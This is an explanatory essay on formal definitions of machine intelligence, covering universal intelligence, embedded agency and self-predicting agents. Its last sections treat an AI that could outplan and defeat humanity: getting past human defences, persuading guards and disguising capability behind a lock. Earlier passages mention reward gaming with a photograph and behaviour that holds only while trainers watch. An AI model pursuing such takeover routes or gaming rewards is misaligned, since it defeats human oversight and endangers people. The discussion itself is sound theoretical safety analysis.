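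Goals cause a similar difficulty, because data from physics and history are equally probable whether our world rewards growing tomatoes or winning elections. Unless the data include the agent's real rewards, updating on them narrows the environments to worlds like ours but leaves the goals weighted by simplicity. The resulting score covers many goals in the actual universe, so it differs from the agent's value in μ*.

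One reader of the post replied that the agent is supposed to learn from such data by itself. This objection is somewhat persuasive if the evaluator uses the new weights to test agents that start with no evidence. B might then beat A only because its designers had built the right facts into it. If the weights were based on enough evidence, the agent hard-wired for one maze would again get a perfect score.

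But the evaluator can give the same data to every agent before the test. Each agent then learns from the data itself, and the posterior weights determine only which worlds the evaluator tests it in. AIXI would calculate the same posterior weights from the data, so it would still have the highest score on its own reference machine. An agent that ignored the data would do badly. This seems to be the best version of the proposal, though no agent with finite resources could take in everything that people have observed.

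### Choosing goals and environments separately

Another reader of the post pointed to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's capability to achieve goals in environments, relative to prior distributions over both. In the notation used so far, with ρ(μ) as the weight of an environment, γ(g) as the weight of a goal g, and V(π,μ,g) as the agent's expected success at that goal in that environment, one can write it as:

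Σ ρ(μ) γ(g) V(π,μ,g)

Separating goals from environments solves part of the difficulty with posterior weights. An evaluator could take ρ from evidence about our world and γ from a survey of what people want AI systems to do, so useful goals would not need short programs to receive substantial weight.

Goertzel's definition leaves the choice of distributions open. If ρ and γ together reproduce the universal prior, the formula gives Υ. If ρ puts all its weight on the actual world, it gives a score over many goals in the actual universe. Both sides of the dispute could accept the definition and still disagree about ρ. Its main advantage is that they have to state their choice openly, whereas with a reference machine the choice is implicit in the details of a programming language. Goertzel also has an "efficient" version, which adjusts the score for the computing resources used.

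### Environments that contain other agents

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the universal prior leaves out the most important feature of our world, other minds. Some computable environments contain life, and some of those contain intelligent life, but on many reference machines their total weight is almost zero. In their view, using such weights may be like designing an intelligence test for Mars. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children had similar abilities with space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks. If social skill is what mainly separates humans from other apes, a measure that hardly tests it will miss the difference.

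They therefore proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It starts with a base environment μ that has room for m agents. The environment is drawn at random with probability 2^(-K(μ)), and each of its inhabitants with a probability that falls in the same way with the length of its program. Then the world runs. At every step, an agent whose average reward so far is R, on a scale from −1 to 1, dies with probability:

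d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

New agents replace those that die. If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, an agent with the best possible average has a 1% risk of dying at each step, one with an average of 0 has a 26% risk, and one with the worst possible average has a 51% risk. With a small constant probability c, a new base environment also replaces the old one while the agents stay. This favours agents that can adapt over agents that fit one particular habitat.

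After i steps, successful agents have become more common. If q(π) is the probability of finding agent π at that stage, the weight of an environment together with its population is:

p(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = 2^(-K(μ)) × q(π₁) × … × q(πₘ)

At i = 0, most inhabitants are very simple programs. The more steps the world has run, the more likely an evaluated agent is to meet sophisticated ones, just as mammals are far more likely to be found on Earth today than in the Precambrian. All agents have the same body, so success reflects behaviour, whereas on Earth bacteria can thrive without being intelligent.

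The distribution is realistic in only one respect. It has no continents, hands or languages unless they happen to emerge, and its habitats can vanish suddenly, unlike real ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deliberately avoid copying human surroundings, because a test built from those would be anthropomorphic and useless far above the human level. They also admit that their distribution is uncomputable in many ways and leaves much unspecified, including the values of i, m and c and the rule for dying.

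The Darwin-Wallace distribution also depends on the choice of reference machines, since one machine supplies the base environments and another supplies the first agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that, in theory, some single machine could have a universal prior that roughly matches this distribution, but finding that machine would be much the same task as defining the distribution.

As a practical substitute, they suggest building the population in stages. Evaluators would test a group of agents together, keep the best performers, and test the next group among them. A follow-up, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* by Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), placed several learning algorithms in cooperative and competitive settings to study how the other agents' intelligence affects such a test.

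### Two tests from 2011

Whether a fairly natural machine gives sensible rankings is partly an empirical question, which Legg and Veness tried to answer by estimating Υ through sampling. If a computer writes a program by choosing bits at random, a particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(-ℓ), so short programs automatically appear more often. An agent's score, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sampled environments.

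They based their reference machine on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 computing steps in any round, as well as those that never read the agent's actions or never produced any output. One bit of each program determined whether its rewards were reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

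Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. The simplest acted at random. The next simplest was Freq, which works like the crude table-keeping program that Legg and Hutter had ranked above Deep Blue. Then came three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except the tests of MC-AIXI, which needed much more computing time.

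With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness expected, from the random agent up to MC-AIXI. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents, probably because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20 made no qualitative difference.

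These results should somewhat reassure anyone worried about dogmatic machines. BF was the first and only machine that Legg and Veness tried, and it gave a reasonable ranking without any adjustment. But they call this a single data point, and their variations on BF were small. The agents were also easy to rank, since all but the random one were general learners of increasing sophistication. A specialist with built-in knowledge of the real world would have tested the critics' objection better. The experiment also didn't examine whether AIQ predicts success at anything people care about. When Legg and Veness looked at programs of about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

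Also in 2011, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same test to people and to a program in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. They simplified a universal test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed earlier. A player moves among a few cells along with two other figures, Good and Evil, which follow fixed repeating patterns. Good leaves positive rewards behind and Evil leaves negative ones. The player can see all the cells but has to work out which figure is which. There were seven exercises, with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 moves.

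Twenty people from a university department took the test, and so did an ordinary Q-learning program. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play scores 0 on average, the people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few people, the data are roughly compatible with anything from a human lead of 0.05 to a program lead of 0.09. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, and complexity was more closely related to the program's results than to the people's.

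The conditions favoured the program, Q-learning, in some ways. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on similar exercises, and the people couldn't forget one exercise before they began the next. The researchers didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they took the result as a sign that the test wasn't general enough.

Legg and Veness suspected that the random structure of the environments suited algorithms better than people. The interface also used neutral symbols, so that nothing would have a hidden meaning for humans. That was fair to the program, but it removed nearly everything people bring from the actual world, such as language, knowledge of objects and experience with other people. These account for much of what humans can do and Q-learning can't, but they could hardly affect the score.

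The experiment is weaker evidence against Υ itself, because its environments came from a small, hand-designed class, each size appeared only once, and the patterns were short. Υ would include environments in which a person's other abilities matter, but with a simple reference machine it would give those environments very little weight. Someone who thinks the people were clearly more intelligent than the program therefore has a reason to want weights that favour environments like our world. Those who trust the universal prior could instead accept that humans may not be far ahead of a simple learning program across all computable environments, a possibility Legg and Hutter had left open.

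## Agents that are part of the world they act in

With enough evidence about which world is real, the weights can be changed until agent B's score is almost 1. Suppose B needs a year of computing to choose each action. The score still correctly describes B's rule, because in Legg and Hutter's framework every environment waits while the agent computes, even one that reproduces our physics exactly. Changing the weights can't correct this, since they determine only how much each environment counts.

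In that framework the agent is outside the environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. Critics call this view Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the material world. A real agent is embedded in the world, because its program runs on a physical machine. The world can slow the machine down, damage it, copy it or change the program. Only some of these events have a counterpart in an environment μ.

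| What happens to a real agent | Can an environment μ represent it? |
| --- | --- |
| Its arm breaks | Yes. Some actions stop having any effect. |
| Someone switches it off for good | Roughly. All later rewards are zero, but the agent goes on choosing. |
| Its processor slows down | No. Choosing an action takes no time. |
| A fault alters its memory | No. The rule always receives the true history. |
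| Someone rewrites its program | No. The rule π never changes. |
| It meets an exact copy of itself | Partly. An environment can contain a copy of one particular agent, but every other agent meets that same copy. |

The actual-universe criterion has the same problem if it relies on V(π,μ*). That value is the reward a rule would get in our world if it ran outside that world, used no resources and had a perfect memory. A machine that follows the same rule on a real computer may get far less.

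### Could AIXI expect to die?

AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the computable worlds it considers contains it. In the online essay *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob, who speaks for the author and Yudkowsky, debates the consequences with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

Their main example is a robot, controlled by AIXI, that could drop an anvil on its own head. Rob thinks AIXI would expect its experiences to continue afterward. If it had spent its whole life in a laboratory, it would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had learned about its camera, it might even think that smashing the camera would improve the view.

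Xia suggests letting the programs that AIXI considers produce a special symbol for death. Rob replies that a program with a rule that has never applied is longer than one that carries on as before. Xia answers that AIXI can at least predict an endless blank. After the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, for example, it might well predict 2 and then zeros forever. Rob accepts the example but doubts that the moments before a fatal accident look like a countdown. Every punishment in AIXI's past has eventually ended, so the simplest program that fits its history will probably predict that the next one ends too.

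Rob's argument may prove less than he wants. A program that simulates the laboratory in detail, including the camera and its cable, can predict without an extra rule that a crushed camera sends nothing. AIXI could then expect a blank screen and no reward. Damage to its reasoning is a harder case, because AIXI values each action on the assumption that it will keep choosing as well as before. If a magnet near the memory chips would make a real approximation of AIXI choose badly for an hour, AIXI's calculation would not account for that.

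Xia also proposes training AIXI by lowering its rewards whenever it reaches for the anvil. Rob objects that AIXI would learn to avoid what its trainers consider dangerous, and perhaps only while they were near the punishment button. Small, temporary punishments also wouldn't teach it about permanent loss, so it might still jump off a cliff to see whether there was a large reward at the bottom.

People have never experienced their own deaths either, but they see others die and conclude that they can die too. Rob argues that AIXI couldn't draw this conclusion even after observing an identical machine break, because it doesn't model itself as one of those machines. AIXI still has the highest possible Υ, since no anvil in any of the environments can damage the agent.

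### A game against a copy

Hutter also designed AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per round. A contributor to *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* explains that, loosely speaking, AIXI-tl is provably as intelligent as any other program within its length limit, apart from constant factors.

In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky claimed to have a problem that would defeat AIXI-tl. He promised a fair challenge that someone could physically set up, with success measured only by reward. He said a human could solve it by a kind of reasoning that AIXI-tl lacked. Legg guessed that the challenge involved Gödel statements, which are true but unprovable within a given mathematical system. Yudkowsky said it was something quite different. He expected AIXI-tl to far outperform humans at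 recognising such statements, because it would learn from its punishments whatever rule the examiner was using.

His challenge was a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In this game, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Say they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

AIXI-tl treats the other player's choice as part of the environment, independent of its own. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, so defecting is better whatever p is. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and each gets $1. A person who faces an exact copy in an identical room can reason that both will choose alike, so each will get $3 by cooperating or $1 by defecting, and therefore cooperate. Some decision theorists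 reject this reasoning because neither choice causes the other, but two people who follow it leave with more money than the two copies of AIXI-tl.

AIXI-tl can't include itself among its hypotheses, because it has to run every program within its limits and so needs far more than t steps per round. Repeating the game might help, though. The two copies would see that their moves always match, and "the other player does whatever I do" is a short program. An agent that gave this program enough weight would cooperate, even though the program is wrong about how the other player works. The challenge is therefore most convincing when the copies play only once, or when cooperation requires something more complicated than matching moves.

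Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AI system at the time, had told Yudkowsky that he didn't believe humans could easily solve physical problems that AIXI couldn't. He admitted that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI, and he expected to learn more from experiments with working systems than from theory alone. In a later online discussion, one user complained that Yudkowsky was judging minds by a few hand-picked games, when other games would make the same abilities look useless or harmful. Another replied that the prisoner's dilemma was not an obscure choice, since it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation.

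A better defense of AIXI-tl is that its optimality result compares agents in the same environment, whereas in this game the human plays another human and AIXI-tl plays a copy of itself. The game is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, but it shows that the theorem doesn't cover a situation anyone could create with two computers. In the table's terms, Υ can include an environment that contains a copy of AIXI-tl, but no single environment can give each agent a copy of itself.

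### Limited time and memory

AIXI-tl is also a poor guide to what a real computer should do. Even with l at only 100 bits, there are more than 10³⁰ programs to try. The contributor who described the optimality result warned that this may make the constant factor very large and concluded that AIXI-tl was not a good way to build an intelligent machine. Another contributor, however, estimated that human-level intelligence on silicon would be tractable.

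Stuart Russell had included such limits in his criterion of "bounded optimality" in 1995, before anyone had defined AIXI. Orseau and Ring describe it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). An evaluator fixes the hardware and lets each program run for a set time per step, such as 0.01 seconds. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the hardware performs a default action, and the program continues its calculation in the next step. The best program is the one with the highest weighted value on that hardware. B would do very badly, because the hardware would perform the default action for a year at a time. However, the ranking depends on the hardware, so one chess program can be best on a phone and another on a supercomputer.

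Limited resources are even more important to the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite computing power, must respond in real time and may face problems that nobody prepared it for. AIXI has insufficient knowledge too, but Wang considers it a poor model of intelligence because, with unlimited computation, it never has to decide what to ignore or when to stop thinking.

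Unlike Legg and Hutter, Wang includes limited resources in his definition of intelligence, but this doesn't imply the actual-universe criterion. A new system that adapts well but knows little may achieve less in our world than one with many ready-made answers, yet only the first fits his definition. The definition also doesn't provide a score, which would require a separate measure of how well a system adapts.

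### Letting the world run the agent

Orseau and Ring wanted an equation whose solution would be an agent that someone could build. They began by combining Legg's measure with Russell's, so that a program has a fixed number of computing steps and a fixed amount of memory. Each time the program chooses an action, it also chooses the program that will replace it, which may be an improved version of itself.

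They then moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent still proposes its next version, but the environment determines what that version will be. For example, a programmer might install an upgrade, or an accident might erase half the code. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write its memory directly. At this stage, an imaginary outside computer with unlimited power still runs the code.

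Finally, they removed the outside computer and let the environment run the agent as well. There is no need for a time limit any more, because an agent can think only as fast as its world allows. The evaluator sets only a maximum length for the starting program, say L bits. Let π₁ be that program and πₜ the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of what has happened so far is then:

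V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over everything the agent's part of the world could contain next, and ρ gives the probability of each possibility. The utility function u assigns the history so far a value between 0 and 1. The weight of step t is γₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The last term applies the same formula to the rest of the future. The best agent is the starting program of at most L bits with the highest V(π₁).

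One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The starting program is a pattern in a small square of the grid. A critical part of this pattern is its "heart", and u is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart. Suppose only three steps count, each with a weight of 1/3, and an unprotected heart has an even chance of surviving each step.

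| Starting program | Heart survives step 1 | Survives to step 2 | Survives to step 3 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| Builds a rough shield in step 1 that works 90% of the time | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.45 |
| Calculates for two steps, then has a perfect shield | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The program with the perfect shield loses because the world keeps changing while it calculates. Under Υ, calculation takes no time, so the program would have had the shield from the start.

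Υ gives a learner and a lookup table of all its responses the same score. Orseau and Ring's embedded measure also distinguishes between these two, because they are different programs and a table with 2³⁰⁰ entries can't fit within any realistic size limit L.

But an environment that can read the agent's code can also treat agents differently for arbitrary reasons. For any agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all such environments.

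The boundary between agent and world is clear at the first step, when the programmers have L bits to fill, but it may disappear soon afterwards. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and u may depend on the whole grid. Orseau and Ring suggest that πₜ is then just a window onto whichever part of the world the evaluator uses to assign a value. They also remark that only the processes that produce the starting program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice, although the programmers are part of the world too. The theory leaves open where an agent ends and what it means for an agent to live or die.

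### Is this an actual-universe measure?

The answer depends on ρ. Because nobody knows the true environment for certain, Orseau and Ring recommend treating ρ as a universal distribution biased towards what people do know. This is close to using posterior weights, and it makes the measure an ensemble criterion. They would also accept using only an accurate model of the real world, though they consider that arguably unrealistic. With such a model, V(π₁) would be an expected outcome in the actual universe.

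Even this version relies on counterfactuals. To find the best agent, an evaluator has to compare how the world would go with each possible program in the same starting place, though only one program can actually be there. The measure also uses a single utility function, u, so it doesn't test whether an agent could pursue many different goals. To test that, an evaluator would have to average over several utility functions.

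Hard-wired agents do well if ρ describes just one world. The agent that knows the 20 turns of its maze needs only 20 bits for the route, plus a little more to follow it. But if a maze has a million irregular turns and the length limit L is 10,000, no starting program can contain the whole route, so the best one would have to find most of its way by exploring. The length limit therefore partly substitutes for the wide range of environments in Υ, since it forces an agent to learn whatever its designers couldn't fit in the program.

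Soares (2015) raises a more basic problem in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. The measure requires someone to provide a ρ that already describes our beliefs about the world, so he thinks it does little to explain how an embedded agent should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring themselves concede that they greatly lack insight into ρ.

### What a better measure would need

Soares asks what an embedded version of Solomonoff's prediction problem would look like. One can't test a program in every computable world, because most of these worlds don't contain it. One could restrict the test to worlds that do, but nobody has defined exactly what it means for a world to contain a program. The test worlds also have to include the real world, whose laws may differ from present-day physics.

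Soares then shows why resource limits alone don't solve the problem. A predictor that considers only worlds needing at most t computing steps per turn must itself use more than t steps to compare them all. Any world that runs the predictor must then also need more than t steps, so the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence. An embedded agent has to reason about a world too large for it to simulate, and in 2015 Soares knew of no satisfactory theory of such reasoning.

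His "Heating Up" game illustrates the same point about action. A box contains ten prizes. An agent can easily take one, or it can get all ten by cracking the box open, which requires a very long calculation. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes. Two programs might both choose to crack the box, one using an efficient method and the other using one that overheats its processor. The first gets ten prizes and the second gets none. Both programs map histories to actions in the same way, so they are the same π and Υ gives them the same score.

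Orseau and Ring's formula could give these two programs different values if ρ described the hardware and the thermometer. It would also avoid a puzzle that Soares raises. If a deterministic agent in a deterministic world is certain to take one prize, it isn't clear what it means to ask what would happen if it took ten. This question doesn't arise in their formula, because it compares different starting programs rather than different choices by the same program. An agent inside the world may still need an answer in order to decide.

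One participant in *solomonoff cartesianism*, an online discussion, thought that updateless decision theory had already solved much of this. An agent using that theory works out what would follow, in each possible universe, if its decision procedure gave a certain output. Everything that runs the procedure gives the same output, so an agent facing its own copy would take into account that the copy's output will match its own. Another participant explained that such an agent would also avoid the anvil, because less of the world would depend on its decisions after it was destroyed. Critics replied that the theory doesn't specify which universes to consider, how to weight them, or how to find the parts of a universe that run one's own procedure.

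Another participant proposed an "updateless intelligence metric" that scores programs written for an abstract robot and accounts for limited computing resources. Its simplicity prior covers whole universes, whereas AIXI's covers only what an agent might observe. It is another ensemble criterion and, like Orseau and Ring's measure, defines the best program of a given length without identifying that program.

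Soares also wants the score to depend on what happens in the world. Suppose designers reward an agent whenever its camera shows smiling faces. An agent with a high Υ would probably find it easiest to put a photograph in front of the camera. To prevent this, an evaluator could score the amount of diamond the agent creates, defined as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the evaluator would have to find the carbon atoms inside a program that models the universe, perhaps one based on undiscovered physics. The actual-universe criterion has the same difficulty whenever the goal concerns the world rather than the agent's observations.

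### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work has tried to give universal agents some knowledge of themselves. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues define Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour from its past behaviour instead of planning every future action in advance, as AIXI does. It estimates how much reward each immediate action would lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. They prove that under suitable conditions Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and reaches the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence. A high Υ therefore doesn't require AIXI's exhaustive planning, but Self-AIXI is still separate from its environment.

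*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and co-authors, describes agents that are uncertain about themselves as part of the universe and predict their own actions together with their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, if the other player's choice matches the agent's own with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Meulemans and his co-authors show that these agents can cooperate where ordinary agents can't, and that idealised versions, which start from a form of Solomonoff's prior, can make consistent predictions about one another.

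Predicting one's own actions could also help with the magnet, because a hypothesis about the whole universe can include the agent acting erratically after its memory is damaged. But an agent that has become almost certain of what it will do has little evidence about what would happen if it did something else, and it needs to compare the two to choose. In 2025, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter studied a variant of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as a single sequence drawn from the universal prior. They formalized commonly alleged failures of AIXI as an embedded agent and proved that these failures occur within this theory.

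## What an AI that threatens humanity shows

AIXI's failures as an embedded agent are cases in which an agent with the highest Υ would do badly on a real machine. Critics can also point to the opposite case, an agent with a low Υ that is extremely capable in the real world. The most alarming example is an AI that could defeat humanity. One can set out the argument in three premises:

1. An AI that could outplan and defeat humanity in this universe is highly intelligent, however badly it would do in other universes.
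2. Υ could rank such an AI low.
3. A definition of intelligence that ranks it low is wrong.

The critic concludes that performance in the actual universe must count.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in exactly this form. Yudkowsky came close in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he wrote that a good definition should recognise very high intelligence in something that can build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy. It should not give a high rating to something that would fail to make a simple cart despite having hands and wanting to make one. He had also once shared a panel with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued that no machine could be intelligent. Yudkowsky asked whether that would still be true of a program that rewrote itself, travelled to Alpha Centauri and built a Dyson sphere there. A critic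 of Υ could use both remarks, although neither was about Υ.

The premises don't quite show that intelligence should be judged only in the actual universe. If they are all true, Υ is the wrong definition, but the right one could still be an average over many worlds, weighted differently. Υ already counts performance in the actual universe, if that universe is computable, though with an extremely small weight. A critic has to add the premise that Υ goes wrong because it counts other worlds at all.

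### What separates the AI from an asteroid

An asteroid or a virus could wipe out humanity, but neither is intelligent. The ability to defeat humanity is therefore not enough to show intelligence, so the argument depends largely on the word "outplan."

Yudkowsky compared asteroids with tigers when he defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. If astronomers notice an asteroid early enough, people can deflect it with a nuclear weapon or even a can of black paint, and it won't correct its course. A tiger will follow someone who runs or dodges, and will wait under the tree if they climb one, but it can't defend itself against a tank or poisoned meat.

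Suppose people could defend themselves in ten ways, and the defence they actually choose fails against every threat in the table. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Threat | Defences it would overcome | Does success depend on good choices? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An asteroid that nobody has noticed | 1 of 10 | No |
| A virus | 4 of 10 | No |
| An object the size of the Moon | 10 of 10 | No |
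| A program that fires a huge arsenal at random | 10 of 10 | No |
| An AI that outplans people | 9 of 10 | Yes |

The actual outcome is the same in every row. Like the agent hard-wired for one maze, the unnoticed asteroid succeeds only because everything happens to be in the right place. The Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives seven minutes late may miss. The AI, however, would still have won if people had done almost anything else.

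Counting the defences an AI could overcome isn't enough to show that it is intelligent, though, because an object the size of the Moon would overcome all of them. The program with the arsenal would too, and any other program at the same controls would do about as well. In a 2007 blog discussion of Υ, someone joked that if the reward were age, stones would be very intelligent. Legg replied that all agents do well in some environments and all do badly in others, and that only environments where rewards depend on the agent's actions separate smart agents from dumb ones. To call the AI intelligent, we have to consider how a worse decision-maker would do in its position, as well as how the AI would do against different defences. Both comparisons are counterfactual, but they are about this universe.

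A virus is a harder case because it does adapt, in a way. Some of its copies mutate, and those that escape a drug or vaccine spread. A biologist in the same blog discussion thought Legg and Hutter's definition described fitness, an organism's ability to survive and reproduce, rather than intelligence. Dividing success by resources could make the problem worse. As one forum user pointed out, bacteria might then rank above humans, because they achieve far less but also use far less. The AI seems different because it could prepare for a vaccine before anyone had made one, and could use the same foresight for a different goal. A virus adapts by producing huge numbers of variants, most of which fail, and its adaptations only help it make more viruses.

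One participant in the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* suggested that an asteroid is dangerous because it could greatly increase the Earth's entropy, roughly its disorder, while a powerful optimiser is dangerous because it could greatly decrease that entropy. Another replied that an optimiser might be trying to maximise entropy, and a third that creating entropy doesn't take much intelligence. These replies seem right, since a ruined city may look much the same whether an asteroid or an optimiser destroyed it.

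A more promising suggestion in the discussion was to put several optimisers in a room and see which one is left at the end. The user who proposed this added that it makes sense only if the ranking is robust, so that an optimiser with a much higher rank nearly always wins. The ranking might not be robust, since three programs could beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and an inert object such as a large stone might outlast them all. But the test does include opposition, which matters a great deal because, as another participant noted, even a simple algorithm can have immense optimisation power when left alone and almost none once competent agents try to stop it.

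The threatening AI is thus highly intelligent partly because of what it would do against defences that people never try. If it would have lost to people who cut the power on Tuesday instead of Monday, it was lucky. So "however badly it would do in other universes" can't cover every situation other than the actual one. The premise is much more convincing if the phrase covers only worlds very different from ours.

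### Could such an AI have a low Υ?

Any AI that could defeat humanity can easily be modified to have a very low Υ while remaining formidable in our world. The modified AI first observes 1,000 bits and compares them with a stored recording of irregular noise. If they match, it runs normally. Otherwise, it repeats one action forever. In our world, the designers play the recording whenever they start the AI, so it always runs normally. But the computable environments that begin with those bits have a total weight of only about 2^(-1000). The AI's Υ is therefore almost the same as that of a program that only repeats that action, while its value in the actual environment has hardly changed.

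Many people would say that the locked AI is still intelligent and that the lock only hides its intelligence, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. The AI's Υ depends on whether the lock counts as part of the agent. If the lock is part of π, Υ is very low. If the lock is a separate device that switches the AI on, it belongs to the environment, and the AI's Υ is the same as it would be without the lock.

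The case would be more troubling for Υ if it arose without such a trick. In *A Formal Definition of Intelligence for Artificial Systems*, Legg and Hutter rate a specialist such as Deep Blue low. Could an AI that overcomes every human defence be a specialist in this sense? Yudkowsky suggested that humans operate in something like "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes". An AI that outplans people has to be good at much the same things, and many of the simple environments that carry most of the weight in Υ are lawful too.

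People can also build simple environments as defences, which is a more direct reason to expect the AI to do well in them. If the AI couldn't learn to alternate between two buttons, people could protect a power station with a door that opens only when someone does that. They could make a lock from almost any simple game the AI failed to learn, much as Orseau argued that people can run nearly any environment on a computer. So to defeat all such defences, the AI would apparently have to master a great many simple games.

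The AI might not have to play them, however. One of Yudkowsky's criteria in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* is that a definition should respect creative shortcuts. A chess player, for example, could take the opponent's queen off the board by hand. The AI could ignore the two buttons and persuade a guard to open the door. If it were persuasive enough, it might get through every door on Earth this way and never learn to alternate. Persuasion would be worthless in an environment that consists only of two buttons.

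The timing of rewards could also lower the AI's score. Suppose the prizes in a simple game are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An AI used to human opponents might spend three rounds checking whether the game is a trick. It would miss prizes worth 7/8 and could earn at most 1/8 afterwards. A crude program that misses only the first prize would earn 1/2. In a long struggle with humanity, though, three wasted rounds would make no difference.

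The experiment in which 20 people scored slightly below an ordinary Q-learning program is a small piece of evidence in the critic's favour, because humans have driven many other species to extinction and Q-learning poses no such danger. However, the test was narrow, and it measured how individuals performed with a few minutes to learn a game rather than what humanity can do collectively.

A realistic AI able to defeat every defence would probably do at least fairly well in simple environments, so a very low Υ would be surprising. It would be less surprising if some harmless general learner ranked above it. The ranking also depends on the reference machine, and Hibbard showed that the choice of machine can make a different agent rank above AIXI. The premise is therefore possible, which is enough for a counterexample to a definition. But people's judgement about the counterexample will be less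 clear the more artificial it is.

### Does a definition have to serve as a warning?

A theorist might find Υ useful for proving theorems about learning even if a government would be making a serious mistake by relying on it to decide which AI systems are safe. The definition of work in physics can be misused in a similar way. Physicists define work as force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, so a porter who stands still with a heavy suitcase does no work on it. This doesn't refute the definition, but a hotel manager who used it to avoid paying the porter would be misusing it.

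This defence is weaker if the definition is meant to capture what people already mean by "intelligence". Legg and Hutter say that it captures machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense". This is a stronger claim than that Υ is a useful technical quantity, and ordinary judgements can provide counterexamples to it. If most people would confidently call the AI that defeats humanity highly intelligent, but it has a lower Υ than a crude table-keeping program, Legg and Hutter have to explain why people are wrong or claim less for the definition.

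Defenders of a working definition of intelligence can reasonably ask for some tolerance. MIRI argued that people should not wait for an exact definition before discussing advanced AI seriously, just as they had not waited for one before discussing self-driving cars. It noted that people have also had pornography for millennia without defining it precisely. But it still wanted a working definition, because a term that carries no information is useless. One strange case is a good reason not to use such a definition in that case, but not to give it up altogether.

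A definition of intelligence that ranked every agent correctly would still make a poor warning, because danger also depends on goals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complex for the agent to use. He treats the thesis as a warning to AI designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The same level of intelligence might also lead to very different outcomes. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, claim that AI far surpassing humans could destroy everything people value if uncontrolled, but could benefit humanity enormously if controlled.

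The actual-universe criterion is no better as a warning of danger. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power an endless search for evidence that the coin is really gone. People on Earth would lose their sunlight, yet the AI's optimisation power is at most one bit, because about half of all outcomes would have satisfied the goal anyway. Its expected reward is at most 1, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing.

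An impossible goal could have the same effect. If an AI gets a reward only for building a perpetual motion machine, its value in the actual environment is zero, even if it dismantles the planet for materials. Neither criterion is adequate as a warning, because both measure how well the agent achieves its own goal rather than how it affects everyone else.

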